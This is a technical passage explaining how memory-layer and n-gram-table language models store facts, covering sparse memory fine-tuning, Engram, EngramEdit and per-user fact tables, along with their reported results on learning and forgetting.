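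Some recent designs avoid the search. *MoME* (Li, Sigal and Liao, 2026) gives each token in the vocabulary, or each group of similar tokens, a row of several slots. The token determines the row and its hidden vector determines the slots within it, so "python" can lead to different slots in texts about programming and texts about snakes. Tables indexed by hashed word sequences need no search either, and *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) reports that the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such tables in two of its layers.

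### When a slot's address can move

During the original training, Lample and colleagues jointly updated the values, the sub-keys and the network that computes the queries. They used a higher learning rate for the values because each training step updates only the few that the model reads.

Changing one ordinary key can redirect a query, as in the four-slot table, but changing one sub-key changes the addresses of a whole row or column of slots. Suppose a training step changed the right sub-key (0, 1) in the small table to (0, −1). Its score for the example query would fall from 3 to −3. All three slots in that column would then score too low to be selected, and the query would read two slots from the first column instead. In a table with 1,000 sub-keys per side, changing one sub-key changes the addresses of 1,000 slots.

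Lin and colleagues avoid this in later updates by freezing everything except the values of the slots they train. Their model has one memory layer, in the 12th of its 22 layers. Frozen layers compute the query for each token, and the memory layer compares that query with frozen keys, so the same text reads the same slots before and after the update. An engineer can therefore work out which texts a write will affect before making it, by running sample text through the model and recording which slots each token reads.

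In a model with several memory layers, an update can change which slots a query reads even if the keys are frozen. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* describes a Qwen model with separate tables of 16,384 slots at layers 6, 12 and 18. A write at layer 6 changes that layer's output, which feeds into the queries at layers 12 and 18, so those queries could read different slots. Memory+ has the same problem, and because its three layers share one table, a single changed value can also alter the output at all three. To find these shifts, an engineer would have to run the same text through the model before and after the update and compare the slots it reads at every memory layer.

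## How does sparse memory fine-tuning decide which slots to change?

Sparse memory fine-tuning trains the values of about 500 slots per batch, which it chooses by comparing how often the batch reads each slot with how widely ordinary text uses it. In the model that Lin and colleagues trained, every token reads 128 slots, 32 in each of four heads. (The paper mistakenly gives the total as 1,024.) A batch of 64 short sentences holds up to 4,096 tokens, so it can make more than half a million reads.

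Lin explains why this matters in a post about the method, *The Continual Learning Problem* (2025). To predict the word after "Barack Obama was", the model might read slots 53, 6111 and 9235. One may hold something about Obama, while another may help with the grammar of what usually follows "was". Training on a sentence about Obama would change both slots, and changing the grammar slot would affect a huge number of unrelated sentences.

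The same problem occurs in ordinary weights, where it is harder to see. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats factual recall as a store that pairs a key for each subject with an answer. If a model learns a new fact whose subject has key $k_{\text{new}}$, the step shifts the answer scores of an old subject by an amount proportional to

$$\eta\,(k_{\text{new}} \cdot k_{\text{old}}).$$

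If Milan's key overlaps with the keys of many new places in Greece, learning those places can eventually push Milan's score for Greece above its score for Italy. Forgetting rises with the total overlap and the learning rate, and falls with the model's confidence in the old answer. In the paper's experiments, with the amount of new data held fixed, ranking four sets of subjects by overlap gave the same order as ranking them by forgetting. With slots, an engineer can see some of this overlap by checking which slots the model reads for both of two inputs. The slots it reads for nearly all text are therefore the riskiest to change.

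### Scoring the slots

Before fine-tuning starts, Lin and colleagues run 1,000 random batches of general web text through the model. This is the background corpus, and they record which slots each of its batches reads. They do this once and can store the result with the model. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Run the new batch through the model and count how many times it reads each slot.
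2. Score each slot by this count and by the number of background batches that read it.
3. Take a gradient step on the values of the $t$ slots with the highest scores. The keys, the other slots and the rest of the model stay frozen.

The score is TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a formula from document search. Search engines use it to find the words that characterise a document, which are the ones that occur often in it and rarely elsewhere. Here slots take the place of words and batches take the place of documents:

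$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{n(i) + 1}.$$

In this formula, $c(i)$ is the number of times the new batch reads slot $i$, $|B|$ is the number of background batches, and $n(i)$ is how many of those batches read slot $i$ at least once.

Suppose a batch makes 10,000 reads. Slot A helps with grammar, and nearly all text uses it. Only text about the batch's subject uses slot B heavily.

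| | Reads in this batch | Share of reads | Background batches that read it | Log factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slot A | 400 | 0.04 | 990 of 1,000 | 0.010 | 0.0004 |
| Slot B | 60 | 0.006 | 4 of 1,000 | 5.3 | 0.032 |

The batch reads slot A almost seven times as often as slot B, but slot B's score is about 80 times higher. If all 1,000 background batches read a slot, its log factor is $\log(1001/1001) = 0$, so its score is zero no matter how often the new batch reads it.

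All the slots that a token reads still contribute to the model's output during training, including those that the step won't change. If $y_n$ is the weighted sum of values that token $n$ retrieves, and $p_{n,i}$ is the softmax weight it gives slot $i$, the update is

$$v_i \leftarrow v_i - \eta\, m_i \sum_n p_{n,i}\, \frac{\partial L}{\partial y_n},$$

where $m_i$ is 1 for a selected slot and 0 for any other. A selected slot that the tokens read with small weights therefore moves only slightly.

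A given text always reads the same slots in this model, so an engineer with the training batches and the background counts can work out before training which slots each step will select.

### What the models learned and forgot

Lin and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, comparing their memory model with an ordinary model that had the same base design and training data.

For the first task, the researchers turned 1,000 questions from the trivia dataset TriviaQA into statements. Each batch held 64 paraphrases of one fact, each in its own sequence so that the model couldn't copy the answer from an earlier paraphrase. The researchers padded shorter sentences to the full length and excluded the slots read at the padding positions from training. They trained 500 slots per step, which is 0.05% of the table.

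For the second task, the researchers took the Wikipedia pages cited for 100 questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and split them into 1,824 chunks of about a paragraph each. For each chunk, they generated a batch of varied synthetic texts and took a gradient step on that batch before moving to the next chunk. Because these batches held more information, the researchers trained 10,000 slots per step.

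After the trivia task, scores on NaturalQuestions fell by 11% with sparse memory fine-tuning, 71% with LoRA and 89% with full fine-tuning. These are percentages of a low starting score. The ordinary model presumably started at about 0.14, which is what it scored when the learning rate was too small to have any effect, so a fall of 89% would leave about 0.015. The memory model started slightly higher.

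Both baselines did much better on the documents, probably because the synthetic texts were more varied than paraphrases of a single sentence. They could match sparse memory fine-tuning on the new questions, but they still caused much more forgetting.

A method can forget less by learning less, so Lin and colleagues also varied the settings of each method and plotted learning against forgetting. They tried four learning rates for full fine-tuning, several sizes and learning rates for LoRA, and between 25 and 1,000 trained slots for sparse memory fine-tuning. They measured forgetting with HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible ending for a short passage. Sparse memory fine-tuning gave a better trade-off across the range. This is stronger evidence than the three percentages, because a single badly chosen setting for LoRA could not explain it.

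However, a fall in a test score doesn't show that training erased the old knowledge. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a transformer on invented biographies and then fine-tuned it on new ones. When the answers to the new facts all came from one part of the vocabulary, recall collapsed for old facts with other kinds of answers. Recall then partly recovered as training continued, although the old facts never appeared again. The training had pushed the hidden vectors of all the old facts in the same direction, which stopped the model from giving the right answers but left the differences between the facts mostly intact. When the researchers subtracted this shared shift, the collapse disappeared.

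Some of the answers behind the 71% and 89% losses could still be recoverable. Lin and colleagues measured scores and did not test for this, so the percentages may overstate how much knowledge the training destroyed, although a user gets a wrong answer either way. Slots limit both the loss of access to knowledge and its destruction, because an input that reads no changed slot gets the same output as before.

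### Which parts of the method matter

The memory layer alone does not protect against forgetting. When Lin and colleagues fine-tuned every weight in the memory model, its loss on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose to 3.87, compared with about 1.5 for the ordinary model before it learned anything new.

Training every slot that a batch read worked about as well for learning as training the top 500, but caused more forgetting. Ranking slots by read count alone, without the background corpus, also gave similar learning and more forgetting when the number of trained slots was the same. With only 50 trained slots, this rule fell further behind on both new and old facts. The choice of rule matters less as more slots are trained, since any two rules select the same slots once they select all of them.

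The researchers also changed the background corpus. When they used the 1,000 trivia facts themselves, the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more. That corpus shows which slots distinguish one trivia fact from another, but not which slots the model needs for everything else. NaturalQuestions, which they also used to measure forgetting, worked about as well as general web text.

Knowing the test in advance didn't help. Lin and colleagues point out that the score protects slots that many of the questions read but gives little protection to a slot that matters for just one question. With 1,000 background batches, the log factor is 6.9 for a slot that none of them reads and 6.2 for a slot that one of them reads, so use by one batch lowers the score by only 10%. Common knowledge is well protected, but a slot holding an obscure fact from the model's original training is almost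 as exposed to overwriting as an empty one. An average score on a general question set may not reveal such losses.

Lin and colleagues first trained all their models with AdamW, a common optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight. Sparse memory fine-tuning already caused less forgetting than the other methods, and switching to plain gradient descent (SGD), which uses one step size for all weights, reduced it further. The researchers say only that AdamW's features can interact with sparse updates in unexpected ways. One likely reason is that AdamW enlarges small gradients, so a slot the batch barely uses can change as much as one it uses heavily.

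SGD did not rescue the other methods. This table gives a selection of their results on the trivia task.

| Method with SGD | Learning rate | New facts (F1) | NaturalQuestions (F1) | GSM8K loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, almost no change | 0.000005 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 1.5 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.11 | 1.7 |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.2 | 0.58 | 0.09 | 2.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.02 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
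| Full fine-tuning | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.01 | 3.5 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12 |

With learning rates of 2 and 5, sparse memory fine-tuning scored above 0.7 on the new facts and kept the GSM8K loss below 1.5. Full fine-tuning at a rate of 2 destroyed the ordinary model (last row). The baselines also passed 0.7 when trained with AdamW, but they forgot much more. The comparison of 11%, 71% and 89% uses the best optimiser for each method.

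### The core set

A model trained on "A cat named Vienna appeared in the TV series Rising Damp" should be able to answer "What was the name of the cat in Rising Damp?" Since only values change, the model can do so only if training changes at least one slot that the question also reads. The question isn't available during training, and each paraphrase reads a somewhat different set of slots.

Lin and colleagues looked for the slots that the model reads for the question and for all its paraphrases, which they call the core set. For most facts, this set had about 100 to 500 slots. They then found the fewest slots, chosen by TF-IDF score, that they could train and still have the model answer the question.

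| Fact | Slots in the core set | Trained slots needed to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The cat in *Rising Damp* was called Vienna | 169 | 25 |
| Swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin received a four-year ban | 477 | 25 |
| Walter Hagen was the first US-born winner of golf's British Open | 193 | 100 |

The size of the core set is a poor guide to how many slots the model needs. The swimmer's core set is almost three times as large as the cat's, but 25 slots were enough for both. The true minimum could be lower, because 25 was the smallest number in the reported sweep.

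The 25 slots may not all belong to the core set, because the method picked them without seeing the question. To compare the two sets, the researchers marked where the tokens in several example sentences read core slots and where they read the 100 top-scoring slots. These positions generally matched, often at the edges of names. This is encouraging, but the researchers judged the match by eye from a few examples and did not report how many of the selected slots were in the core set.

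The main trivia experiment trained 500 slots for each fact, though a few dozen would have been enough for some facts. For those facts, the list of changed slots probably includes many that the answer doesn't depend on, and an auditor couldn't tell from the list which ones they are.

### Adding slots to a finished model

Lin and colleagues put the table into their model before its original training, which is impossible with a model that is already trained. Goyal and colleagues tried to add tables to a trained model, the half-billion-weight Qwen2.5. Replacing three feed-forward blocks with new memory layers immediately made the model worse. They then trained the new layers on general assistant conversations, a stage they call healing, before teaching the model any facts.

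The modified model learned trivia facts within a few hundred steps. The fully fine-tuned model learned less in the same time, and its loss on GSM8K rose. The evidence is rough because the paper shows these results only as curves and describes its set-up inconsistently, reporting 20,000 healing samples in one place and 10,000 in another.

The same four researchers ran a more careful comparison in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*. They tested two ways of installing the memory layers. One replaces the feed-forward block, as before. The other keeps the block and adds the memory layer's output to it, multiplied by a small number $\alpha$:

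$$\text{output} = \text{FFN}(x) + \alpha \cdot \text{mem}(x), \qquad \alpha = 0.01 \text{ at the start}.$$

The researchers tested two rules for choosing slots, TF-IDF and a new one based on KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. After a healing stage on 50,000 assistant responses, they trained the model on 60,000 four-choice medical exam questions from MedMCQA. Each step changed at most 512 slots in each of three tables, or about 1.4 million numbers, compared with about 9 million for LoRA and 494 million for full fine-tuning. They measured forgetting with TriviaQA and perplexity on Wikipedia text.

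| Method | MedMCQA (%) | Perplexity | TriviaQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen | 34.4 | 13.1 | 25.6 |
| Block replaced, KL | 35.4 | 16.6 | 17.9 |
| Block replaced, TF-IDF | 35.5 | 16.5 | 20.7 |
| Block kept, KL | 36.9 | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Block kept, TF-IDF | 34.6 | 12.8 | 25.5 |
| Block kept, $\alpha$ trained, KL | 37.8 | 13.1 | 22.3 |
| Block kept, $\alpha$ trained, TF-IDF | 36.9 | 13.5 | 24.5 |
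| LoRA | 39.0 | 15.5 | 19.3 |
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8 | 18.9 | 16.3 |

Sparse memory fine-tuning that kept the original block and used the KL rule raised accuracy on the medical exam by 2.5 points, with almost no forgetting. LoRA raised it by 4.6 points and full fine-tuning by 5.4, but accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 6 points with LoRA and by 9 with full fine-tuning.

Replacing the block failed, as the model gained about one point on the exam but lost 5 to 8 points on TriviaQA. The discarded block had held part of what Qwen learned in its original training, and a short healing stage did not restore it. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem because their model had no trained block to replace.

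These results support slots less strongly than Lin and colleagues' sweep does, because the sparse method learned about half as much as LoRA. LoRA would probably also forget less with a lower learning rate, and the paper tests only one LoRA setting. The exam has 1,000 questions, and at accuracies near 35% the random choice of questions can shift a score by about 1.5 points. The researchers also say that they did not separate the effects of sparse updates and the healing stage. Either could therefore explain the perplexity of 12.7, which is slightly better than the original Qwen's.

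Training $\alpha$ makes an update harder to audit. Each of the three memory layers has a single $\alpha$ that scales the output of every slot in the layer, so changing it can alter the answers to questions that read none of the selected slots.

### Choosing between the two rules

TF-IDF looks at how many background batches read a slot at all. The KL rule compares the slot's share of the reads in the new batch, $p_{\text{batch}}(i)$, with its share of all background reads, $p_{\text{bg}}(i)$:

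$$\text{score}(i) = p_{\text{batch}}(i) \cdot \log \frac{p_{\text{batch}}(i)}{p_{\text{bg}}(i)}.$$

(The full version adds small constants to avoid dividing by zero.) A slot that the batch reads less than usual gets a negative score.

In the earlier example, slot A receives 4% of the reads in the batch. If it also receives 3% of the background reads, its KL score is $0.04 \times \log(0.04/0.03) \approx 0.012$. Slot B receives 0.6% of the reads in the batch. If it receives 0.01% of the background reads, its score is $0.006 \times \log 60 \approx 0.025$. Slot B still ranks higher, but its lead has shrunk from a factor of 80 to a factor of 2.

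If slot A instead receives only 1% of the background reads, spread over the same 990 batches, its KL score rises to 0.055 and overtakes slot B's, while its TF-IDF score stays at 0.0004. The KL rule can thus select a slot that nearly all text uses, if the new batch uses it much more than usual.

This fits the results with a trained $\alpha$, where the KL rule gained 0.9 points more on the medical exam than TF-IDF and lost 2.2 points more on TriviaQA. The researchers suggest that the KL rule keeps updating the same heavily read slots, some of which may hold facts. The rules differed most when the block was kept and $\alpha$ was fixed. In that setting, TF-IDF, which had worked for Lin and colleagues, raised the exam score by only 0.2 points.

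Goyal and colleagues found that the better rule depends on the task. TF-IDF preserved more of the model's ability on NaturalQuestions when it learned trivia facts, while the KL rule kept training more stable when it learned SimpleQA facts. Their version of the KL rule estimated background use from the number of batches that read a slot, because they had not counted individual reads. The result also depends on the background corpus, which was web text for Lin and colleagues and assistant conversations for the Qwen models.

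All of these experiments used small models, with 0.5 to 1.3 billion weights in the base design, and mostly tested factual questions. The Qwen researchers note that instruction following, programming and multi-step reasoning may deteriorate differently. Lin expects memory layers to work better in larger models, because small ones have to pack several kinds of information into the same weights, but the experiments described here did not test this for sparse memory fine-tuning. She also grants that looking facts up in an external store is a more natural solution if a model only needs to learn facts.

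The experiments did not specifically test whether the method can replace knowledge that appears often in ordinary text. If a country elects a new president, the old president's name may be stored in slots that the model reads often on the background corpus. TF-IDF gives those slots low scores, so an update would mostly write the new name to other slots and leave the old one in place.

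## What happens when a slot's address is a sequence of words?

If a slot's address is a sequence of words, as in an n-gram table, the words of a text determine which slots the model reads. An engineer can find out which slots a text uses by searching it for those sequences, whereas a memory layer requires running the text through the model. This makes it easy to predict which texts a write will affect, but the model can miss a fact if the question uses different words from the ones the fact was stored under.

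### From words to rows

Engram, which Cheng and colleagues at DeepSeek and Peking University released in January 2026, is a layer that sits at a few points in an ordinary transformer. In their 27-billion-weight model, it does the following for each token:

1. It merges tokens that differ only in details such as capital letters, so "Apple" and "apple" count as the same token. This shrinks the vocabulary by 23%.
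2. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens, and passes each sequence through eight hash functions. Each function gives a row number in its own table, so every token reads 16 rows.
3. It joins the 16 rows into one vector $e$ and computes a key $W_K e$ and a value $W_V e$ from it, using trained matrices.
4. It compares the key with the token's hidden vector $h$ to get a gate $\alpha$, a number between 0 and 1, and multiplies the value by it.
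5. It mixes the result with the gated values of a few earlier tokens and adds it to the hidden vector.

The gate is

$$\alpha = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h) \cdot \text{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where norm rescales a vector to a standard length, $d$ is the number of entries in it, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the rows don't fit the context, the gate should be close to 0 and the model mostly ignores them.

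Two sequences that share a row in one table will rarely share one in the other seven, so the model can usually distinguish them.

Plots of the gate show it opening at the end of names such as "Alexander the Great" and set phrases such as "By the way". However, the model computes eight gates per token, and the researchers plotted the ones that best matched this pattern.

The row numbers are available in advance, so a server can fetch the rows from ordinary memory while the graphics processor works on earlier layers. Adding a table of 100 billion weights this way slowed an 8-billion-weight model by only 2.8%.

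Unlike a write to a memory layer, a write to an Engram table never changes which rows a later layer reads. It can still change how strongly a later Engram layer uses its rows, because the gate depends on the hidden vector.

*EngramEdit* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that several large models now have tables of this kind. The paper describes LongCat-Flash-Lite as a mixture-of-experts model with 68.5 billion weights, 31.4 billion of them in n-gram tables. This model has no gate and averages the vectors from its rows with the token's own vector before the first layer. The paper also lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses a gate, as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash does.

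### What a model loses without its table

Cheng and colleagues tested what the table contributes by setting its output to zero in the trained model and changing nothing else. The model kept 29% to 44% of its original scores on factual questions, with TriviaQA the lowest. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in the supplied text, it kept 81% to 93%.

The researchers warn that removing the table can cause other disruption, because the model always had it during training. They therefore focus on these two kinds of task, where the difference was clearest.

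The result shows that the model needs the table to answer factual questions, but the answers may not be stored there. The paper's other experiments suggest that Engram takes over work that early layers normally do, such as combining the tokens of "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person. If the model can't recognise a name, it can't recall facts about that person, even if those facts are stored elsewhere.

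The table also seems to do more than store facts. Compared with a mixture-of-experts model of the same total size, Engram raised the score on TriviaQA from 48.8 to 50.7 and on PopQA, another factual test, from 19.2 to 19.4. The gain on BBH, a set of reasoning tasks, was larger, from 50.9 to 55.9.

*User as Engram* (Li, 2026) repeated the switch-off test on a much smaller model, which kept 93% of its factual recall and all of its reading comprehension. Factual recall again fell more than reading comprehension, but the gap was far narrower.

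### Why the same address is precise and literal

In a memory layer, paraphrases of a fact tend to share slots because the model computes similar queries for them, but unrelated texts may share those slots too. In an n-gram table, apart from hash collisions, two texts read the same row only if they contain the same sequence of tokens, regardless of what the texts mean.

Suppose someone writes a fact under the words "favorite spice is". The model reads the changed row whenever a text contains that sequence, and only then. But "the spice I like most is" ends in different tokens, so the model reads different rows and misses the fact.

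The change can still spread within a text that contains the sequence. Attention lets later tokens draw on the altered hidden vector, and Engram's mixing step passes the value to tokens up to nine places later. Exact locality therefore holds for texts without the sequence and, in texts that contain it, for the tokens before it.

The length of the sequence changes the balance between carrying an edit over to new wordings and leaving other facts unchanged. Cai and colleagues applied 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite and varied which sequences the edits could change. The scores below are percentages for the edited wording, new wordings of the same fact, and facts about other subjects. For other subjects, a higher score means the model kept its old answer more often.

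| Sequences the editor could change | Edited wording | New wordings | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens only | 68.9 | 57.8 | 87.4 |
| 3 tokens only | 90.3 | 83.2 | 86.6 |
| 2 tokens only | 98.3 | 96.4 | 84.5 |
| 2, 3 and 4 tokens | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |
| 1, 2, 3 and 4 tokens | 99.0 | 96.0 | 74.6 |

Unrelated texts rarely share a long sequence, but two wordings of the same fact rarely do either. Single tokens appear in so many texts that changing their slots lowered scores on other subjects by about 10 points without improving them on new wordings.

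### Attaching a fact to a name

EngramEdit, the editor in these tests, reduces the wording problem by attaching each fact to the last token of its subject's name. Most rewordings of a question about Danielle Darrieux still contain her name. The editor takes four steps to change her mother tongue from French to English.

First, it asks the model for four paraphrases of "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". It tells the model to vary the words just before the name, because a sequence ending at the name may include them.

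Second, it finds a target by temporarily adding a vector $\delta$ to what the table supplies at the last token of the name, and training only $\delta$ until the model favours "English". The same $\delta$ has to work for all five phrasings. Penalties limit the size of $\delta$ and how much it changes the model's predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a". The model's weights and tables don't change at this stage.

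Third, it lists every sequence of two, three or four tokens that ends at that last token, for all the edits in the batch. It records them in a matrix $A$ with one row per phrasing and one column per sequence. An entry is 1 if the phrasing contains the sequence and 0 otherwise.

Fourth, it works out how much to change each sequence's vector. Each phrasing should receive its target, so the changes to its sequences should add up to $\delta$. If the rows of $B$ hold the targets and the rows of $U$ hold the changes, the editor needs $AU \approx B$. It also charges a penalty $\lambda_j$ for changing sequence $j$, which is larger for short sequences and for common ones. The best compromise has an exact formula:

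$$U = (A^\top A + \Lambda)^{-1} A^\top B,$$

where $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix of the penalties.

Suppose one batch changes both the employer and the hometown of a person called Alex, with one phrasing for each. Let the targets be single numbers, 2 for the employer and −1 for the hometown. With the paper's settings, and sequences too rare to appear in its reference text, the formula gives these changes:

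| Sequence | Employer phrasing | Hometown phrasing | Penalty | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "of Alex" | 1 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.08 |
| "employer of Alex" | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.65 |
| "the employer of Alex" | 1 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.20 |
| "hometown of Alex" | 0 | 1 | 0.11 | −0.37 |
| "the hometown of Alex" | 0 | 1 | 0.06 | −0.67 |

The shared sequence "of Alex" hardly changes, because the two edits push it in opposite directions and changing it carries the largest penalty. Nearly all of the change comes from the longer sequences. The employer phrasing gets $0.08 + 0.65 + 1.20 = 1.93$ and the hometown phrasing gets $0.08 - 0.37 - 0.67 = -0.96$, both close to their targets.

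This works only because each edit has sequences of its own. If both phrasings contained only "of Alex", the formula would change that slot by 0.41. The employer edit would get a fifth of the required change, and the hometown edit would move in the wrong direction. This can happen with two facts about a person whose name is four or more tokens long, because every sequence then lies inside the name and both facts share the same sequences.

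EngramEdit keeps a separate vector for each exact token sequence and adds it whenever the sequence occurs, leaving LongCat's own tables unchanged. Because each vector belongs to one exact sequence, hash collisions can't mix up two edits. The paper also works out how to adapt the method to tables with gates, but all its experiments use LongCat, whose tables have none.

### Two thousand edits, then five thousand

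Cai and colleagues applied 2,000 edits from CounterFact, a collection of deliberately false facts, in batches of 100. Efficacy is the percentage of edited prompts for which the model scores the new answer above the old one, and generalization is the same measure for phrasings not used in editing. Specificity is the percentage of prompts about other subjects for which the original answer still scores above the new one. These tests compare only two answers, so the model could pass and still generate a third answer.

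| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| Fine-tuning expert weights in one layer | 94.9 | 63.6 | 43.8 |
| MoEEdit, an editor for mixture-of-experts models | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Gradient training of the name's sequences | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| The same, with the four extra phrasings | 99.0 | 90.7 | 85.0 |
| EngramEdit without the extra phrasings | 99.5 | 75.0 | 85.6 |
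| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

Ordinary gradient training of the same kind of sequences protected other subjects just as well as EngramEdit did, so most of the protection comes from the addresses. Removing the heavier penalties on reused sequences lowered specificity only from 85.2 to 84.7. The extra phrasings mattered much more, raising EngramEdit's generalization by 22 points.

EngramEdit failed much more often on new wordings that contained none of the sequences it had changed for the fact in question. These made up about 2% of the new wordings but accounted for half of the failures.

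Results were weaker on ZsRE, a set of ordinary factual questions. Efficacy was 97.3 and generalization 93.7, but accuracy on unrelated questions fell from 41.6 to 38.3. In another run, the model kept only about 87% of its originally correct answers after 2,000 edits, a substantial loss for a method meant to leave unrelated knowledge alone.

Neither benchmark's specificity score covers other facts about the edited subject. An edit is most likely to affect these facts, because a sequence inside a name occurs wherever the name does. An edit to Darrieux's mother tongue could alter the vector the model receives in a sentence about her films. The penalty on predictions after "Danielle Darrieux is a" may help, but these scores don't measure how much.

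In the longer CounterFact test, 5,000 edits changed the vectors of 22,778 sequences, and only 49 of the edited facts failed. Different facts shared 285 of the sequences. Of the 49 failures, 48 were among the 433 facts that shared a sequence, so about 11% of those facts failed, as the Alex example would suggest. Shared sequences also make it harder to undo a single edit.

After the 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tests. Each test had only 100 questions, so small changes on any one of them could be due to chance. The largest drop was on a test of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing.

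The researchers also checked whether the model was using the new vectors. After 2,000 edits, it favoured the new answer on 5,850 of 6,000 prompts. For each prompt, they switched off the changes belonging to its fact, an average of 4.7 vectors out of 9,253. The model then failed on 5,228 of the 5,850 prompts, almost as many as when they switched off every change. Switching off the same number of randomly chosen changes, matched for sequence length, caused no failures.

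The model probably already preferred the new answer on the roughly 11% of prompts that survived, since it scored 9.5% on efficacy and 11.2% on generalization before any editing. This is much stronger evidence of where an edit is stored than switching off DeepSeek's whole table gave for facts learned in training.

### A separate table for each user

*User as Engram*, a single-author preprint by Li at the company Pine AI, uses n-gram rows to store personal facts such as the name of someone's doctor. DeepSeek had released code for Engram but no trained weights, so Li trained four small models, the largest with 1.22 billion weights. The paper's results may not carry over to the larger models that companies deploy.

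Li ties each fact to the last few tokens of a prompt rather than to a name. For "My favorite spice is", the last two tokens and the last three tokens hash to about 16 rows. Gradient steps change only those rows until the model predicts the right next word.

A server keeps each user's rows in a small override table. When a request arrives, the server saves the original rows, writes in the user's rows, runs the model and puts the originals back, so one user's rows are absent while the server answers another user. The table for 100 facts takes up 88 kilobytes, compared with 14.2 megabytes for a LoRA adapter. It could also be useful for erasing a person's data.

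Li compared the two methods on text unrelated to the users, measuring the model's prediction error in bits per byte. The largest model's error started at 0.73. A LoRA trained on one user's facts added 1.70 on average, more than tripling the error, while a table of rows added 0.00005.

The factor of about 33,000 between them is mostly because ordinary text rarely contains a user's word sequences, so the rows are hardly ever used. A LoRA doesn't always do this much visible harm. Li also trained user LoRAs on four instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion weights. On those models, accuracy on questions requiring some reasoning about the user rose on average, and at most 20% of users got worse results, compared with 85% on Li's own model.

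A second test compared the hidden vectors before and after a write. For all 16 facts tested, the vectors at every token except the last one in the prompt were identical in every layer. But the prompts that Li prints end where the fact is attached, and a transformer never passes information back to earlier tokens, so the test provides little evidence about how a write affects tokens that come after the changed one.

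Li also found that writes worked much better in a late layer than in an early one. With the same training effort, recall in the largest model was perfect at layer 11 of 20 but only 25% at layer 2. Early writes can work, though, since EngramEdit makes its changes before the first layer and succeeds on 99.5% of edits. One likely reason is that EngramEdit changes the name, which later layers then process, while Li's method has to force the very next word.

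### Paraphrases and growing tables

Li wrote each of four facts under one wording, then tested it in that wording and four others. The model gave the right answer first for all four training wordings and for 6 of the 16 new ones.

| Wording used to write the fact | New wordings that worked | An example that failed |
|---|---|---|
| "My doctor's name is Dr." | 3 of 4 | "Who is my doctor? Dr." |
| "Globex office hours start at" | 2 of 4 | "Globex opens at" |
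| "Stark Industries headquarters is in" | 1 of 4 | "Stark HQ is in" |
| "My favorite spice is" | 0 of 4 | "I love the spice" |

All the successful doctor prompts end in "is Dr." This shared ending could also cause mistakes, because a sentence about someone else's doctor can end the same way, and the model would then read the same rows.

Writing each fact under every expected wording solves the problem for those wordings. In a separate test with 16 facts and four rewordings of each, this gave 96.9% recall, compared with at most 75% for systems that search a list of facts and put the best matches in the prompt. But the rows had been written for those rewordings in advance, so the test didn't measure recall on unexpected wordings. When the question used the original words, the search systems were nearly perfect, while the rows reached 68%.

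That 68% was for a user with 100 facts. With 1,000 facts, recall fell to 35%, and a larger model didn't help. When Li wrote each fact separately into its own private rows, recall stayed at or above 98% up to 1,000 facts, so the drop comes from storing many facts together.

Li rules out hash collisions because the table is more than 99% empty, and attributes the drop to interference between rows that are active together. But a prompt reads only the rows for its own sequences, so another fact's rows can interfere with it only if that fact and the prompt share a sequence. Li generated the facts from templates, so many may have ended in the same two words, which could explain much of the drop.

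The same problem appeared when Li put several sets of facts into one table. Adding two sets of company facts left recall of the first user's facts almost unchanged, at 64%. Adding a second user, whose facts came from the same templates, cut the first user's recall to 8%. According to the paper's abstract, different users' facts land in separate slots, but this is true only if the facts use different words. Separate override tables avoid the conflict because the server never loads two users' rows at once.

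### Questions that need two facts

Li also stored pairs of facts, such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", and asked questions that required both, such as "where does my doctor work?" The model could recall 99% of the individual facts. It answered 91% of the questions correctly when they happened to end in the same words as the second fact, but only 13% when it had to connect the two facts itself. The question doesn't contain the name Patel, so the model never reads the row that says where Patel works.

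Li's remedy is to combine each user's rows with one LoRA adapter that all users share, trained to reason from facts in general. Averaged over three training runs, this combination answered 41% of indirect questions, compared with 7% for a separate LoRA per user. The shared adapter still increased the error on unrelated text by 0.39 bits per byte, and the rows did not increase it further.

Cai and colleagues found that writing out the reasoning also helps. They edited facts from 3,000 multi-step cases in the MQuAKE benchmark. In one, the edits make Fernando Santos a British citizen and Emmerson Mnangagwa the United Kingdom's head of state, and the question asks who leads the country of Santos's citizenship. The model got 9.5% of two-step questions right when it had to answer directly and 36.9% when it reasoned step by step, while the best competing method got 12.6%. Once the model writes "United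 Kingdom" as an intermediate step, the next lookup can find the rows attached to those words. Accuracy fell to 15.1% on four-step questions, where an error at any step can lead to a wrong answer.

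## How do lifelong editors decide when a stored edit applies?

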